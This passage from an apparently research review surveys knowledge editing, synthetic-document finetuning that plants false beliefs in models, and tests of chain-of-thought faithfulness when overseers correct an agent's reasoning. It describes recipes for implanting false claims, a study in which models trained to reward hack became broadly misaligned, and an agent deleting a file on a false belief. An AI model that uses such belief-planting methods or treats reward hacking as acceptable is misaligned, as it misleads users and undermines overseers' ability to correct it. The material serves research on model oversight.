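W′x − Wx = (v* − Wk) · (kᵀx) / (kᵀk)

If another actor's list of numbers overlaps with DiCaprio's by half, that actor gets half the same shift towards Syria. ROME adds a term that limits this spillover, and MEMIT extends the method to many facts at once. However, the overlap between lists need not match the logical connections between facts. If DiCaprio were Syrian, he would probably speak Arabic, but nothing in the formula ensures that the model's belief about his languages changes too.

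### Following a fact to its consequences

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these further changes *ripple effects* in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark has six tests. The examples below use an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | What the edited model should get right |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
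| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is unchanged |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the fact itself and questions about facts the model had known beforehand. Weight edits still averaged between 38 and 66 percent, and scores on subject aliasing, always above 86 percent, raise these averages. On GPT-2, ROME scored about 27 percent on logical generalization and 38 percent on each kind of composition. It also scored 38 percent on relation specificity, so after the edit the model was wrong about most of the facts that should have stayed the same.

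Putting the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", worked better. With LLaMA 7B, it beat ROME by an average of 29 points. GPT-3, which the researchers could edit only through the prompt, averaged between 78 and 90 percent on the three sets of facts. But on two of those sets it scored only 31 and 33 percent on logical generalization, partly because it often declined to answer.

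When a ROME edit to LLaMA failed a ripple test, it had usually disrupted the model's answer rather than left the old one in place. In a sample of these failures, the model gave the old answer in 20.5 percent of cases, abstained with a phrase such as "unknown" in 45 percent, and gave a different wrong answer in the rest. An agent that abstains might at least stop and ask.

These models are old, but *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) still reports high success on the edited fact and much lower accuracy on questions that need several reasoning steps. The gap appeared whether the fact was given in the prompt or edited into the weights, and it was larger in smaller models.

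### Similar gradients, not similar meaning

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, offer an account of which facts change together. The *gradient* of an answer's probability, ∇P, shows how that probability responds to a small change in each weight. If training raises P(x) by a small step η along its own gradient, the probability of another answer y changes by roughly

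ΔP(y) ≈ η · ∇P(x) · ∇P(y)

The second answer becomes more likely if the two gradients point the same way and hardly changes if they are perpendicular. Qin and colleagues therefore measure the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Across two models edited with ROME and MEMIT, this cosine correlated strongly (up to 0.85) with success on implied facts.

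The account also fits some odd mistakes. After the edit that makes DiCaprio Syrian, models complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated statements are very similar, so making one more likely also makes the other more likely. Models also answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks, and the gradient for that wrong answer is closer to the edit than the gradient for "Arabic". When the researchers edited a bilingual model in one language and asked in the other, the gradients for the two languages were nearly perpendicular and the edit mostly did not carry over.

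Qin and colleagues stress that they found a correlation, not a cause. They also found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same. If shared storage fully explained the correlation, one would expect an edit to damage the unrelated facts stored closest to it.

### The model can say it but can't use it

MQuAKE, another benchmark from 2023, consists of questions that require chaining several facts. ROME does poorly on them. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) traces part of the problem to the order of the layers. To name the leader of a person's country, a model has to find the country first. If the edit puts the country in a later layer than the one that holds the leader, the model finds the country too late to use it. Writing the same fact into several layers raised accuracy by 15.5 percentage points, or 96 percent, which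 implies a rise from about 16 to 32 percent. It also made the text less natural and did more damage to other facts.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) examines the same failure after ordinary further training. The models recalled the new fact 97 to 100 percent of the time and could already recall 86 to 91 percent of the second facts. But they correctly answered about 30 percent of the questions that needed both, compared with 51 to 55 percent for the same chains before the edit. In a quarter to a half of the errors, they gave the intermediate answer, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state.

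Shi proposes that training teaches the model to output "Japan" at the end of its computation, while the second step relies on a representation of Japan in the middle layers. To test this, Shi took the original model's activation from reading "Japan" and inserted it where the question mentions the person's country. With one question format, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28 percent to about 55 percent. Inserting the activation for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent. The second step therefore still worked but had been receiving the wrong input.

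Shi then trained models so that a phrase such as "her country of citizenship" produces nearly the same activation as the name of the new country. An added penalty keeps the activations for other people where they were. The table compares this method, LEGIBLE, with ordinary training and with CaKE, which adds practice questions, on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Two-step questions right (%) | Similar facts kept (%) | Unrelated facts kept (%) |
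|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, original facts | 54 | – | – |
| Ordinary training | 30 | 42 | 83 |
| CaKE | 27 | 39 | 82 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 66 | 92 |

This is strong evidence about the mechanism, because Shi could restore the second step by changing one activation. But a single edit also made the model lose a third of the similar facts it had known, such as other people's citizenship.

Shi's models had to answer without a chain of thought. A model that first writes "She is a citizen of Japan" splits a two-step question into two one-step questions, most of which it can answer. This helps an agent only if it writes down the relevant fact during its task. The agent in the backup example will write down the program's flaw when someone asks about the program, but it may not do so while looking for files to delete.

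### Editing the consequences too

If a model doesn't infer the consequences of an edited fact, researchers can edit those in too. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 3,120 candidate rules from Wikidata, a large public database of facts, and had the language model judge which ones hold generally. Under one rule, a person's mother is their father's spouse. When they edit the model to name Carol as Alice's father, they also ask it who Carol's spouse is. If it answers "Mary", they edit it to name Mary as Alice's mother in the same batch.

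On Llama-3-8B, this raised MEMIT's score for logical generalization from 18.6 to 58.7 percent. The share of edits that worked on the original fact fell from 99.8 to 90.0 percent, because MEMIT handles several edits to the same subject badly. An improved version of MEMIT avoided nearly all of that loss and scored 61.5 percent on logical generalization.

The gain is narrow. Dong and colleagues mined rules for the same relations that the benchmark tests, and scores on the composition questions rose much less, from 34.3 to 37.4 percent with MEMIT. The model still doesn't infer the consequence when it needs it. A rule has to exist in advance, and sometimes the rule doesn't settle which fact should change. If Alice gains a new brother, for example, the rule that siblings share a father doesn't determine whether she now has his father or he has hers.

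### Training on documents that take the claim for granted

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a version of *synthetic document finetuning* that has one language model write thousands of documents set in a world where a claim is true, then trains another model on them as ordinary text. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply such training changes a model's beliefs.

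They start with a several-paragraph description of that world, including supporting evidence and implications. A model proposes kinds of documents (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), then specific ideas for them, then writes and revises the documents. The final set has 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs about $80 per claim to generate with the model they mostly used. They mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the trained model doesn't bring up the claim everywhere.

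Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims fell into four groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Events before it ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane |
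| Blatant errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The researchers compared document training with prompting and direct weight edits. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts per claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For the weight edits, they used AlphaEdit, a newer method in the same family as ROME and MEMIT.

**Use in other tasks.** One planted claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at a given temperature. A second model judged whether each response fitted the planted claim or the truth, leaving out unclear ones. Prompted models and document-trained models usually acted on the planted claim unless it was a blatant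 error, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not act on it.

In one coding task, a model that believed in a "Fibonacci" pattern in share prices was asked to improve a trading program. It planned to build the pattern into the code and cited an invented researcher from its training documents. The task mentioned that traders seem to place orders at certain percentages, which was a strong hint, but the model supplied the theory.

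Variety in the documents mattered most here. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. This made little difference to the models' answers to direct questions. But when the documents only paraphrased the original description, the models used the claim much less in estimates and other indirect tasks, which a test of direct recall would have missed.

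The researchers tested how firmly models held a claim in three ways. They told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find errors in text that supported the claim, and had Claude argue against it for four turns. Models given the claim in a prompt often gave it up, but models trained on documents containing it mostly kept it and sometimes tried to convince Claude.

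More reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B kept its planted beliefs with up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and it switched between the false and the true version in at most 10 percent of cases. In one example, it wrote that people often recommend 350°F but still chose 450°F. This fits the finding that models often settle on an answer early in their reasoning.

Beliefs in blatant errors were less stable. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text about it. Whether the model "believes" the law depends on the task.

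Ordinary probes of models' internal representations, trained to tell true statements from false ones, classified most planted claims as true, whether the claims came from prompts or documents. But prompted models often gave up the claim under pressure, so this result alone is weak evidence of how firmly a model holds it.

A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true claims planted in the same model. The researchers trained probes to separate false claims from true ones, then tested them on a claim left out of the probes' training. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all the claims planted through document training about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about events shortly before. However, a probe can separate claims for reasons other than disbelief. For instance, the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise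 than normal web text does.

The study makes a good case that training a model on documents can change what it does. The comparison with AlphaEdit is less fair, because AlphaEdit takes a short subject and object, so the researchers had to break each multi-paragraph story into single sentences. Using more rewordings of each sentence didn't help. The results show that AlphaEdit is bad at planting stories, but not how well it changes a single simple fact.

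The document format may not be essential either. *From Style to Facts*, a study of Google's Gemini 1.5 models, found that models used new knowledge better after training on questions and answers than after training on articles. Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic conversations worked about as well as documents, as long as they trained the model on both the user's and the assistant's messages.

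### What else changes

Edits also change behavior in ways that don't follow from the new fact. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a model edited with ROME sometimes ignored the prompt and wrote about politics in Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. Some of the edits had changed facts such as the capital of Albania. Tests with yes/no answers had shown almost no change.

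Document training has a similar problem. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that a drug for the nerve disease ALS had excellent trial results. When asked for help with a novel about a drug salesperson, the model brought up the drug. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced this, as did starting every synthetic document with a fixed marker that the model saw but was not trained to write, so that it associated the topic with the marker.

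The effects of training spread to other subjects more visibly when the data expresses an attitude. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) trained models on professional advice, on topics such as pricing and investment, that slanted left or right. The models' views on other subjects shifted in the same direction, about three quarters as far as they did after training on openly political economics. Training on human resources material that stressed diversity shifted them about 90 percent as far.

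In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone who felt incapable, worthless or unlovable, or the opposite. After training, the models chose replies that expressed the same belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often on types of question not covered in training, such as how they coped with problems or explained events.

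The training also changed the models' behaviour. On factual questions they could answer, models trained to react as if incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. Some of that difference may be because the second group became more willing to answer. Wu and colleagues predicted the effect before testing it and found it in all five sets of models they tried, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

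The format again mattered, even though the wording stayed the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the belief spread by 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet.

### Do opinions reach actions more easily than facts?

In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a paper from ICML 2026, training a model on liberal or conservative conversations changed its answers to political questions, with a weaker effect on more distant topics. It also changed the model's behaviour in a task that measures gender bias. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy or excessive medical diagnosis changed the sentiment of answers on those subjects but not behaviour in downstream tasks.

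This seems to conflict with the smart oven, where a planted fact did change the code. The tasks may explain the difference. A program for baking cakes needs a temperature, so a model that believes 450°F is normal has an obvious place to use that number. A belief about conditions on farms changes a decision only if the model also cares about those conditions and thinks they are relevant. An opinion comes closer to supplying both. The two halves of the ICML study also used different subjects and tasks, so the study doesn't establish that opinions in general spread further than facts.

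### Who the model thinks it is

A planted belief can depend on the role the model is playing. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 believes some claim even though the claim is false. The model then asserted the claim more often when the system prompt called it Qwen3 than when the prompt called it Claude. Asking it to play the part of Qwen3 had the largest effect.

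The model adopted harmful errors much less, such as a false claim about when a toxic gas can form. When the documents were in the prompt instead of the training data, it attributed the false belief to Qwen3 but did not assert the claim itself. The researchers think the model may partly treat "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to behave as the documents describe. They regard the result as mostly negative because the model often attributed beliefs to Qwen3 without acting on them.

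When the model could not reason in writing, the false claim appeared in its answers within 500 training steps, but reaching the same level took more than 3,000 steps when it could. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the model's beliefs about itself persisted when it took on another role. An overseer who tests an edit under only one system prompt could get a misleading result.

### Planting facts through the prompt

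Document training needs a new training run for each claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to replace these separate runs with a single one. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They then put a new fact in the tag and checked whether the model treated it as its own knowledge.

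On simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, the original model used the fact given in its prompt 9 percent of the time. This rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. On harder questions about a claim's implications and on estimates, the trained model came close to models trained separately on each claim, except for events after its training data ended. It was more likely than those models to mention that the fact came from the prompt in tasks such as debugging code, and to abandon the claim when a user objected twice.

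The low starting figure counts only responses in which the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. In a related test, the original model acted on the fact 30 percent of the time, but did so without citing the prompt only 8 percent of the time. This rule makes sense for Sutradhar and Roger, who wanted models that hold a belief as their own. But someone who corrects a fact usually only needs the model to act on it, so a phrase like "according to the information provided" does no harm.

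They also rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the tag, which raised some scores further. But they note that this may teach the model to stop mentioning the tag without making it believe the fact more. A separate reading of the activations showed few signs that the trained model was treating the tagged facts as false, even before this step.

The researchers also asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. Models trained on a single claim lost much of their ability to tell the difference, while the model trained through the prompt kept most of it.

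### From planted falsehoods to corrected errors

Most of these studies insert falsehoods. This makes the effect easy to detect, because the model would almost never give the false answer otherwise, but conclusions about correcting errors have to be inferred from the results. Cohen and colleagues did include recent true facts, though mostly to update models that had never seen them. Slocum and colleagues planted true claims only as a comparison for their probes.

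Slocum and colleagues found that planting worked better for claims the model already rated as likely, and that this prior probability explained nearly 60 percent of the variation on most measures. True facts should often be easier to plant, since the model's other knowledge should support them. But if a model strongly holds a false belief, it may rate the truth as no more likely than an inverse cube law of gravity, which could make the truth just as hard to plant.

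In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that described reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a test) as acceptable. The models came to speak of it favourably, but when later training taught them to do it, they still became broadly misaligned, as if they had kept the old link between reward hacking and bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add new associations predictably but do not easily override existing ones. This is another reason for caution, because a correction usually has to override an existing association.

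The old belief may also remain in the model after an edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that switching off a small set of weights in an edited model brought back the original facts, including facts that the researchers had not used to choose those weights. This is reassuring if the edit replaced a true fact, but if it corrected an error, the error is still in the model and could return.

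In the backup example, the flaw in one company's program is probably new to the model, and document training instills that kind of claim most easily. But to act on it, the agent also has to override a much older and more general association, that a success message means the job is done.

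## What does a correction's success or failure show about faithfulness?

If an engineer corrects a sentence in a model's reasoning and the model then acts differently, that does not by itself show that the reasoning was a true account of why the model acts as it does. Many people already assume that a model's reasoning is such an account. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that use chains of thought. It classified 217 of them as building a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's actual computation, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

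A correction tests only part of an explanation's faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces people. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, for example when a judge uses it to decide whether an offender is likely to reoffend. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation only approximates the reasoning process and always loses some information.

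### Four claims a correction might support

Suppose the agent in the backup example keeps the original file after an engineer changes "The backup is complete" to "The backup is not complete". One could read this as evidence for any of four claims.

| Claim | Does the successful correction support it? | A further test |
|---|---|---|
| The action is sensitive to the text | Yes, if a neutral rewording has less effect | Repeat both edits over many runs |
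| The agent uses the sentence's content as a reason | Partly | Add "but a second full copy exists" and see whether the agent deletes |
| The text names all the important causes | No | Change something the text leaves out, such as a deadline in the prompt |
| The agent relied on the sentence before anyone edited it | Not by itself | Look at what the agent draws on in unedited runs |

An outcome can depend on a text without depending on the text's ordinary meaning. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's reasoning to notes written on a whiteboard by someone whose memory fails every ten seconds. The writer must be able to continue from the notes, but other people don't have to be able to learn from them how the writer solved the problem.

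Their example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on), working out each one from all the earlier ones. A variant adds 10 to every number it writes down and subtracts 10 when it reads the number back, so it writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and reports 42 as its answer. If someone changes the 24 to 25, the variant reports 44. The answer depends on the written numbers, but a reader who applied the Catalan rule to them as written would expect 1,024.

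The example is hypothetical, but it shows why some successful corrections are better evidence of faithfulness than others. When someone unticks one rubric item and the model's total drops from 7 to 6, the model has picked the right value out of nine, and it is hard to see how it could do so regularly without using the rubric's content. An agent that keeps a file rather than deleting it gives weaker evidence, because it had only two options and might keep the file whenever it reads anything alarming.

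Even when a model's stated reasoning affects its answer, other causes may affect it too. Barez and colleagues cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined a calculation with something like a memorised table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60, but when asked how it got the answer, it described only the school method of carrying digits. Correcting a digit in such an account might well change the answer, but the account would still omit the table. Models also omit a cause when they follow a hint without mentioning it. A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns models against writing things that don't represent their true reasoning and against leaving out things that were causally important.

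The hardest claim to test is that the agent relied on the sentence before the edit, because the experimenter only sees how the agent behaves afterwards. The agent may have decided to delete when it read the log, and written the sentence later. A contradiction in its notes could then make it reconsider. This may have happened with Cox and colleagues' anachronism questions, where a probe could predict the answers before any reasoning, yet mistaken reasoning often reversed them.

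### Five explanations of a failed correction

Now suppose the agent deletes the original even though its reasoning says the backup is incomplete. At least five explanations are possible, and each suggests its own control experiment.

| Explanation | Control experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass: the agent acted on the log directly | Keep the corrected sentence and change only the log | The action follows the log, and the agent's text shows no reaction to the edit |
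| Redundant support: other sentences still say or imply that the backup is complete | Correct them one at a time, then all together | Only the joint correction works |
| Justified self-repair: the agent checked the sentence and had good grounds to reject it | Insert the same sentence with a log that supports it and with one that contradicts it | The agent accepts it in the first case and rejects it in the second, giving the log as its reason |
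| Inability to work out the consequence | Give the agent the sentence without the log, then add what it implies | The agent fails with the sentence alone and succeeds once the implication is there |
| Implausible edit | Put the same content into words the agent might have written at that point | The natural wording works and the engineer's doesn't |

Some of these controls already exist. Pan and colleagues tested whether models could apply a simple rule without any response text to rely on. In the grid world, the inserted sentence named the move itself, so the model did not have to work out what the sentence implied.

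How to control for implausible edits is less settled. Barez and colleagues point out that edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write, so its behaviour can become unpredictable for reasons unrelated to the claim. The test could then overstate or understate a sentence's importance. Barez and colleagues regard separating the effect of the claim from the effect of an implausible edit as an open problem. Using sentences sampled from the model helps, but these may also differ in content from the handwritten ones, as in the blackmail experiments.

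A model may not treat the edited text as its own, as Han and colleagues found with closed models. Largely for this reason, GPT-5.1 counted as faithful in only 13 percent of mathematics cases, compared with 87 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1's score is therefore weak evidence of how it uses its own reasoning.

Bypass and self-repair are also easy to confuse, because the action follows the log in both. If the agent writes "Wait, the log says otherwise", that is some evidence that it took the edited sentence into account. If it doesn't mention the conflict, one has to look inside the model to tell the two apart.

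### Adding two three-digit numbers

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal workings. They argue that testing reasoning by intervention can change the mechanism being tested. They asked gpt-oss-20b to add two three-digit numbers, which it may be able to do with or without written steps.

They built 256 chains of thought in a fixed pattern based on the model's own. For 111 + 435, the chain adds 400 to 111 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546, and states the final sum twice more. Each intermediate result appears twice, as the result of one step and the start of the next.

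In the first experiment, the researchers altered one number and looked only at the next result. For example, if the second 511 becomes 611, a model that relies on it should write 641. The model followed the altered number 39.3 percent of the time, averaged over five kinds of step. Even at the step where it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered number only about half the time.

They then let the model continue freely after edits at 12 positions in each chain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072 continuations, and two people labelled 60 of them.

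| What the model did after the error | Labelled by people (%) | Labelled by Claude (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Openly corrected it | 73.3 | 66.6 |
| Followed it to a wrong sum | 3.3 | 11.7 |
| Added an unnecessary step that led back to the right sum | 10.0 | 15.7 |
| Reasoned from it, then gave the right sum anyway | 13.3 | 6.0 |

In one case of an unnecessary step, the error changed the 100 in 252 + 175 to 500, and the model then subtracted 325 to reach the correct total of 427. Kang and colleagues take such continuations as signs that the model was justifying an answer it already had. They count open corrections and followed errors as signs of real reasoning, but add that an open correction is ambiguous, because the model may have either redone the step or detected that the altered number conflicted with a total it already had.

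The next two experiments focused on the step that adds the tens (511 + 30 in the example). First, the researchers left the text unchanged and inserted the altered number's activations at one layer at a time. The model mostly followed the altered number when the activations were inserted between layers 5 and 19, and mostly kept the original result when they were inserted earlier or later. The researchers suggest that early layers check the number, and that an edit made after the check goes undetected.

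To test this, they controlled the model's *attention pattern*, which sets how much each token draws on each earlier one. They recorded patterns from 20 other sums and imposed them on the edited runs:

| Attention pattern | Model followed the altered number (%) |
|---|---|
| Left free | 21.1 |
| Taken from other edited sums | 14.7 |
| Taken from unedited sums | 73.3 |

The model usually used the altered number when it had to look where it normally looks, but usually didn't when it could look elsewhere. Kang and colleagues conclude that a written step can affect the model's answer in an ordinary run but stop affecting it once someone edits the step. If so, a failed edit doesn't show that the step had no effect before the edit.

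A control in the paper's appendix narrows this conclusion. With attention left free, altering only the first 511 changed the next result in 9.4 percent of cases, altering only the second changed it in 21.1 percent, and altering both changed it in 100 percent. The chain with both edits contains the false equation 111 + 400 = 611, but the model still built on it. In the final sum, altering the last statement alone never changed the model's answer, while altering the last two changed it in 99.2 percent of cases.

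When the model had to supply the next number immediately, agreement between the two copies mattered most. This is the redundant support from the earlier table, and detecting it requires no access to the model's internals. An engineer who corrects only one of two copies of a false number creates the same kind of disagreement, although the study tested only corruptions.

The researchers' own argument also limits the attention result, because imposing an attention pattern is itself an intervention. It may switch off a check that also runs in ordinary sums but finds nothing wrong there. The probabilities the model gave to each result suggest that routes to the original and the altered number were often active together. The 73.3 percent figure therefore shows that the usual route can carry the written number to the next step, but not how much the model depended on that route before the edit.

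The effect also varied between steps. At the step that copies the finished sum, the model followed the altered number less often when either kind of attention pattern was imposed than when attention was left alone. Kang and colleagues repeated the text edits on a small DeepSeek model, which depended on its written steps more often, but they report the experiments on layers and attention only for gpt-oss-20b. They suspect that harder problems would show similar effects because each step would still be easy. That is plausible, but a model that can't reach the total without its written steps would also have to rely on them more.

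### Must faithful reasoning change the answer?

Researchers disagree about whether a model's reasoning is faithful when it rightly rejects a false edit. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, the text is altered to give 112 + 100 as 812. The model writes "Wait", recalculates the sum as 212 and reaches the right total.

Several recent definitions require the reasoning to be a mediator. *CASE* (2026) counts a decision as faithful only if the instruction affects the final answer solely through the chain of thought, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats any direct path from prompt to answer as unfaithful. The model that rejects 812 can pass, because its recalculation is part of the text and the total follows from it, but a model that leaves 812 uncorrected and still gives the right total fails.

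This kind of faithfulness has a drawback. A fully mediated model that had to answer immediately, with no room to recalculate, would have to give the wrong total. *CASE* trains models to depend less on the direct path, which should make them easier to correct but also easier to mislead with a false sentence.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) explains why many researchers insist on using edits to test faithfulness. Reading a chain of thought that has no contradictions can't show whether it is real step-by-step reasoning or an explanation produced afterwards. Researchers therefore make the problem and the reasoning disagree, then see which one the answer follows. But if they look only at the answer, they can't distinguish a model that reads the false step and rejects it from one that never used its reasoning.

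Kang and colleagues make a similar complaint about the mistake-insertion test of Lanham and colleagues. Whether a model openly corrects the inserted mistake or follows it, its response suggests that it is using its written reasoning, but the answer changes only when it follows the mistake.

Han and colleagues do read the text, but their definition still counts an open correction as unfaithful if it returns the model to its original conclusion. Their scores also depend heavily on how finely they check for consistency. When they checked every step instead of treating the reasoning as one block, the share of cases in which Qwen3-32B counted as faithful fell from 73 to 47 percent.

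Macar and colleagues hold that reasoning text can affect behaviour even if it doesn't straightforwardly explain what happens inside the model, and they study that effect directly. On this view, the rejection of 812 is one of the edit's effects, and one would measure how often it happens and what the model does next, without deciding whether the original text was faithful.

Barez and colleagues accept much of the practical case for this view. A monitor can catch a harmful plan if part of it appears in the chain of thought, and on a hard task the model may have to write the plan down to carry it out. But they object to treating a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. Jacovi and Goldberg would agree that usefulness is separate from faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random words as the basis for its right answers and random punctuation for its wrong ones.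 Users would learn when to trust its answers, even though the highlighting doesn't reflect how the system works.

Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, whether the model's response to the false sum is faithful depends on what happened inside the model. If the model found the error by adding 112 and 100 again, its "Wait" and the recalculation describe the process accurately, even though the total never changed. If it only noticed that the sum didn't match a total it already had, the same words are a rationalisation. A change in the final answer is therefore not necessary for faithfulness, and the coded Catalan numbers show that it is not sufficient either.

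Jacovi and Goldberg also say that a test of faithfulness should not depend on the right answers, because people need explanations of a model's mistakes too. Whether the model was right to reject the edit is therefore separate from whether it was faithful. An agent that openly rejects a true correction, for exactly the reason it gives, is as faithful as one that rejects a false sum, even though the engineer has failed to save the file.

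## Can overseers rely on corrections to change what a model does?

An overseer, the person or program that supervises a model, mainly wants the model to take the right action. The engineer in the backup example may not care whether the agent's reasoning was faithful if the original file survives. But before relying on corrections, the engineer needs to know how often they fix a wrong action and how often they spoil a right one.

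### What a working correction needs

For a correction to work, the mistake has to be visible, so the agent must write "The backup is complete" before it deletes anything. The overseer has to know the truth, which means checking the copy itself and not just the misleading log. The overseer then has to pick out the sentence that matters from what may be hundreds. Finally, the agent has to act on the new claim, and the edit must not affect the rest of its work.

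Losses at each step compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent writes down 80 percent of its mistakes. The overseer knows the truth about 90 percent of those and picks the right sentence to edit in 70 percent of those cases, and the agent follows 60 percent of the edits. Corrections then fix 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 of the mistakes, or about 30 percent.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats the monitoring of reasoning as a similar chain of five conditions. When several warning signs appear together, the earliest unmet condition indicates where monitoring first failed. It makes sense to examine a failed correction the same way, since rewording the correction won't help if the overseer had the facts wrong.

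### Can people tell which sentence matters?

In most experiments on corrections, the researchers already knew which claim to edit. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can work out which sentences in a chain of thought depend on which. They collected the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B wrote for 15 school arithmetic problems. They then removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence with random sampling switched off. If the new version meant something very different, they counted the later sentence as dependent on the removed one.

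Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. Each question showed a target sentence, four earlier sentences, and the first words of a changed version of the target. Only one of the four earlier sentences changed the target when removed, and participants had to pick it. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and the best participant scored 48 percent. Neither a technical background nor extra time helped. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right 40 percent of the time.

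One problem says that James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader might well pick the one that gives the length of a sprint. The problem itself also gives that length, so the model could still state it without the sentence that repeats it.

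This test is harder than the task most overseers face, because it asks which sentence the model writes next, and that can change without affecting the answer. The models solved all 15 problems anyway. An overseer wants to know whether the answer or action depends on a false claim, which may be easier to judge. But participants scored only 20.9 percent on Qwen's reasoning, which is below chance, so fluent text can mislead readers. An overseer with several candidate sentences would do better to edit each one and rerun the model than to rely on careful reading.

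### When corrections do more good than harm

Suppose a model is wrong in a share e of cases, and someone applies the same kind of correction to all of them. It fixes a share f of the wrong outputs and disrupts a share d of the right ones. Out of N cases, efN go from wrong to right and (1 − e)dN go from right to wrong. Accuracy therefore changes by

ef − (1 − e)d

which is positive only if

f / d > (1 − e) / e

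If the model is wrong half the time, f only has to exceed d. If it is wrong 10 percent of the time, f has to be more than nine times d, and if it is wrong 2 percent of the time, f has to be more than 49 times d. Corrections therefore have to become more precise as models improve.

The formula reproduces the 5.3-point gain that Shi and colleagues got from their moderate boost on ImageNet, where about 18 percent of the predictions were initially wrong. If only 5 percent had been wrong, the same boost would have lowered accuracy by about half a point.

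An overseer can reduce the harm by correcting only suspicious cases. Let h be the detector's hit rate, the share of wrong outputs it flags, and let a be its false-alarm rate, the share of right outputs it flags. The change in accuracy is then

e·h·f − (1 − e)·a·d

where f and d now refer to flagged cases only. Here is an invented example with e = 0.1, f = 0.5, d = 0.1, h = 0.8 and a = 0.1:

| Out of 1,000 runs (invented) | Correct every run | Correct flagged runs only |
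|---|---|---|
| Wrong runs edited | 100 | 80 |
| Right runs edited | 900 | 90 |
| Wrong runs fixed | 50 | 40 |
| Right runs disrupted | 90 | 9 |
| Net change in right runs | −40 | +31 |

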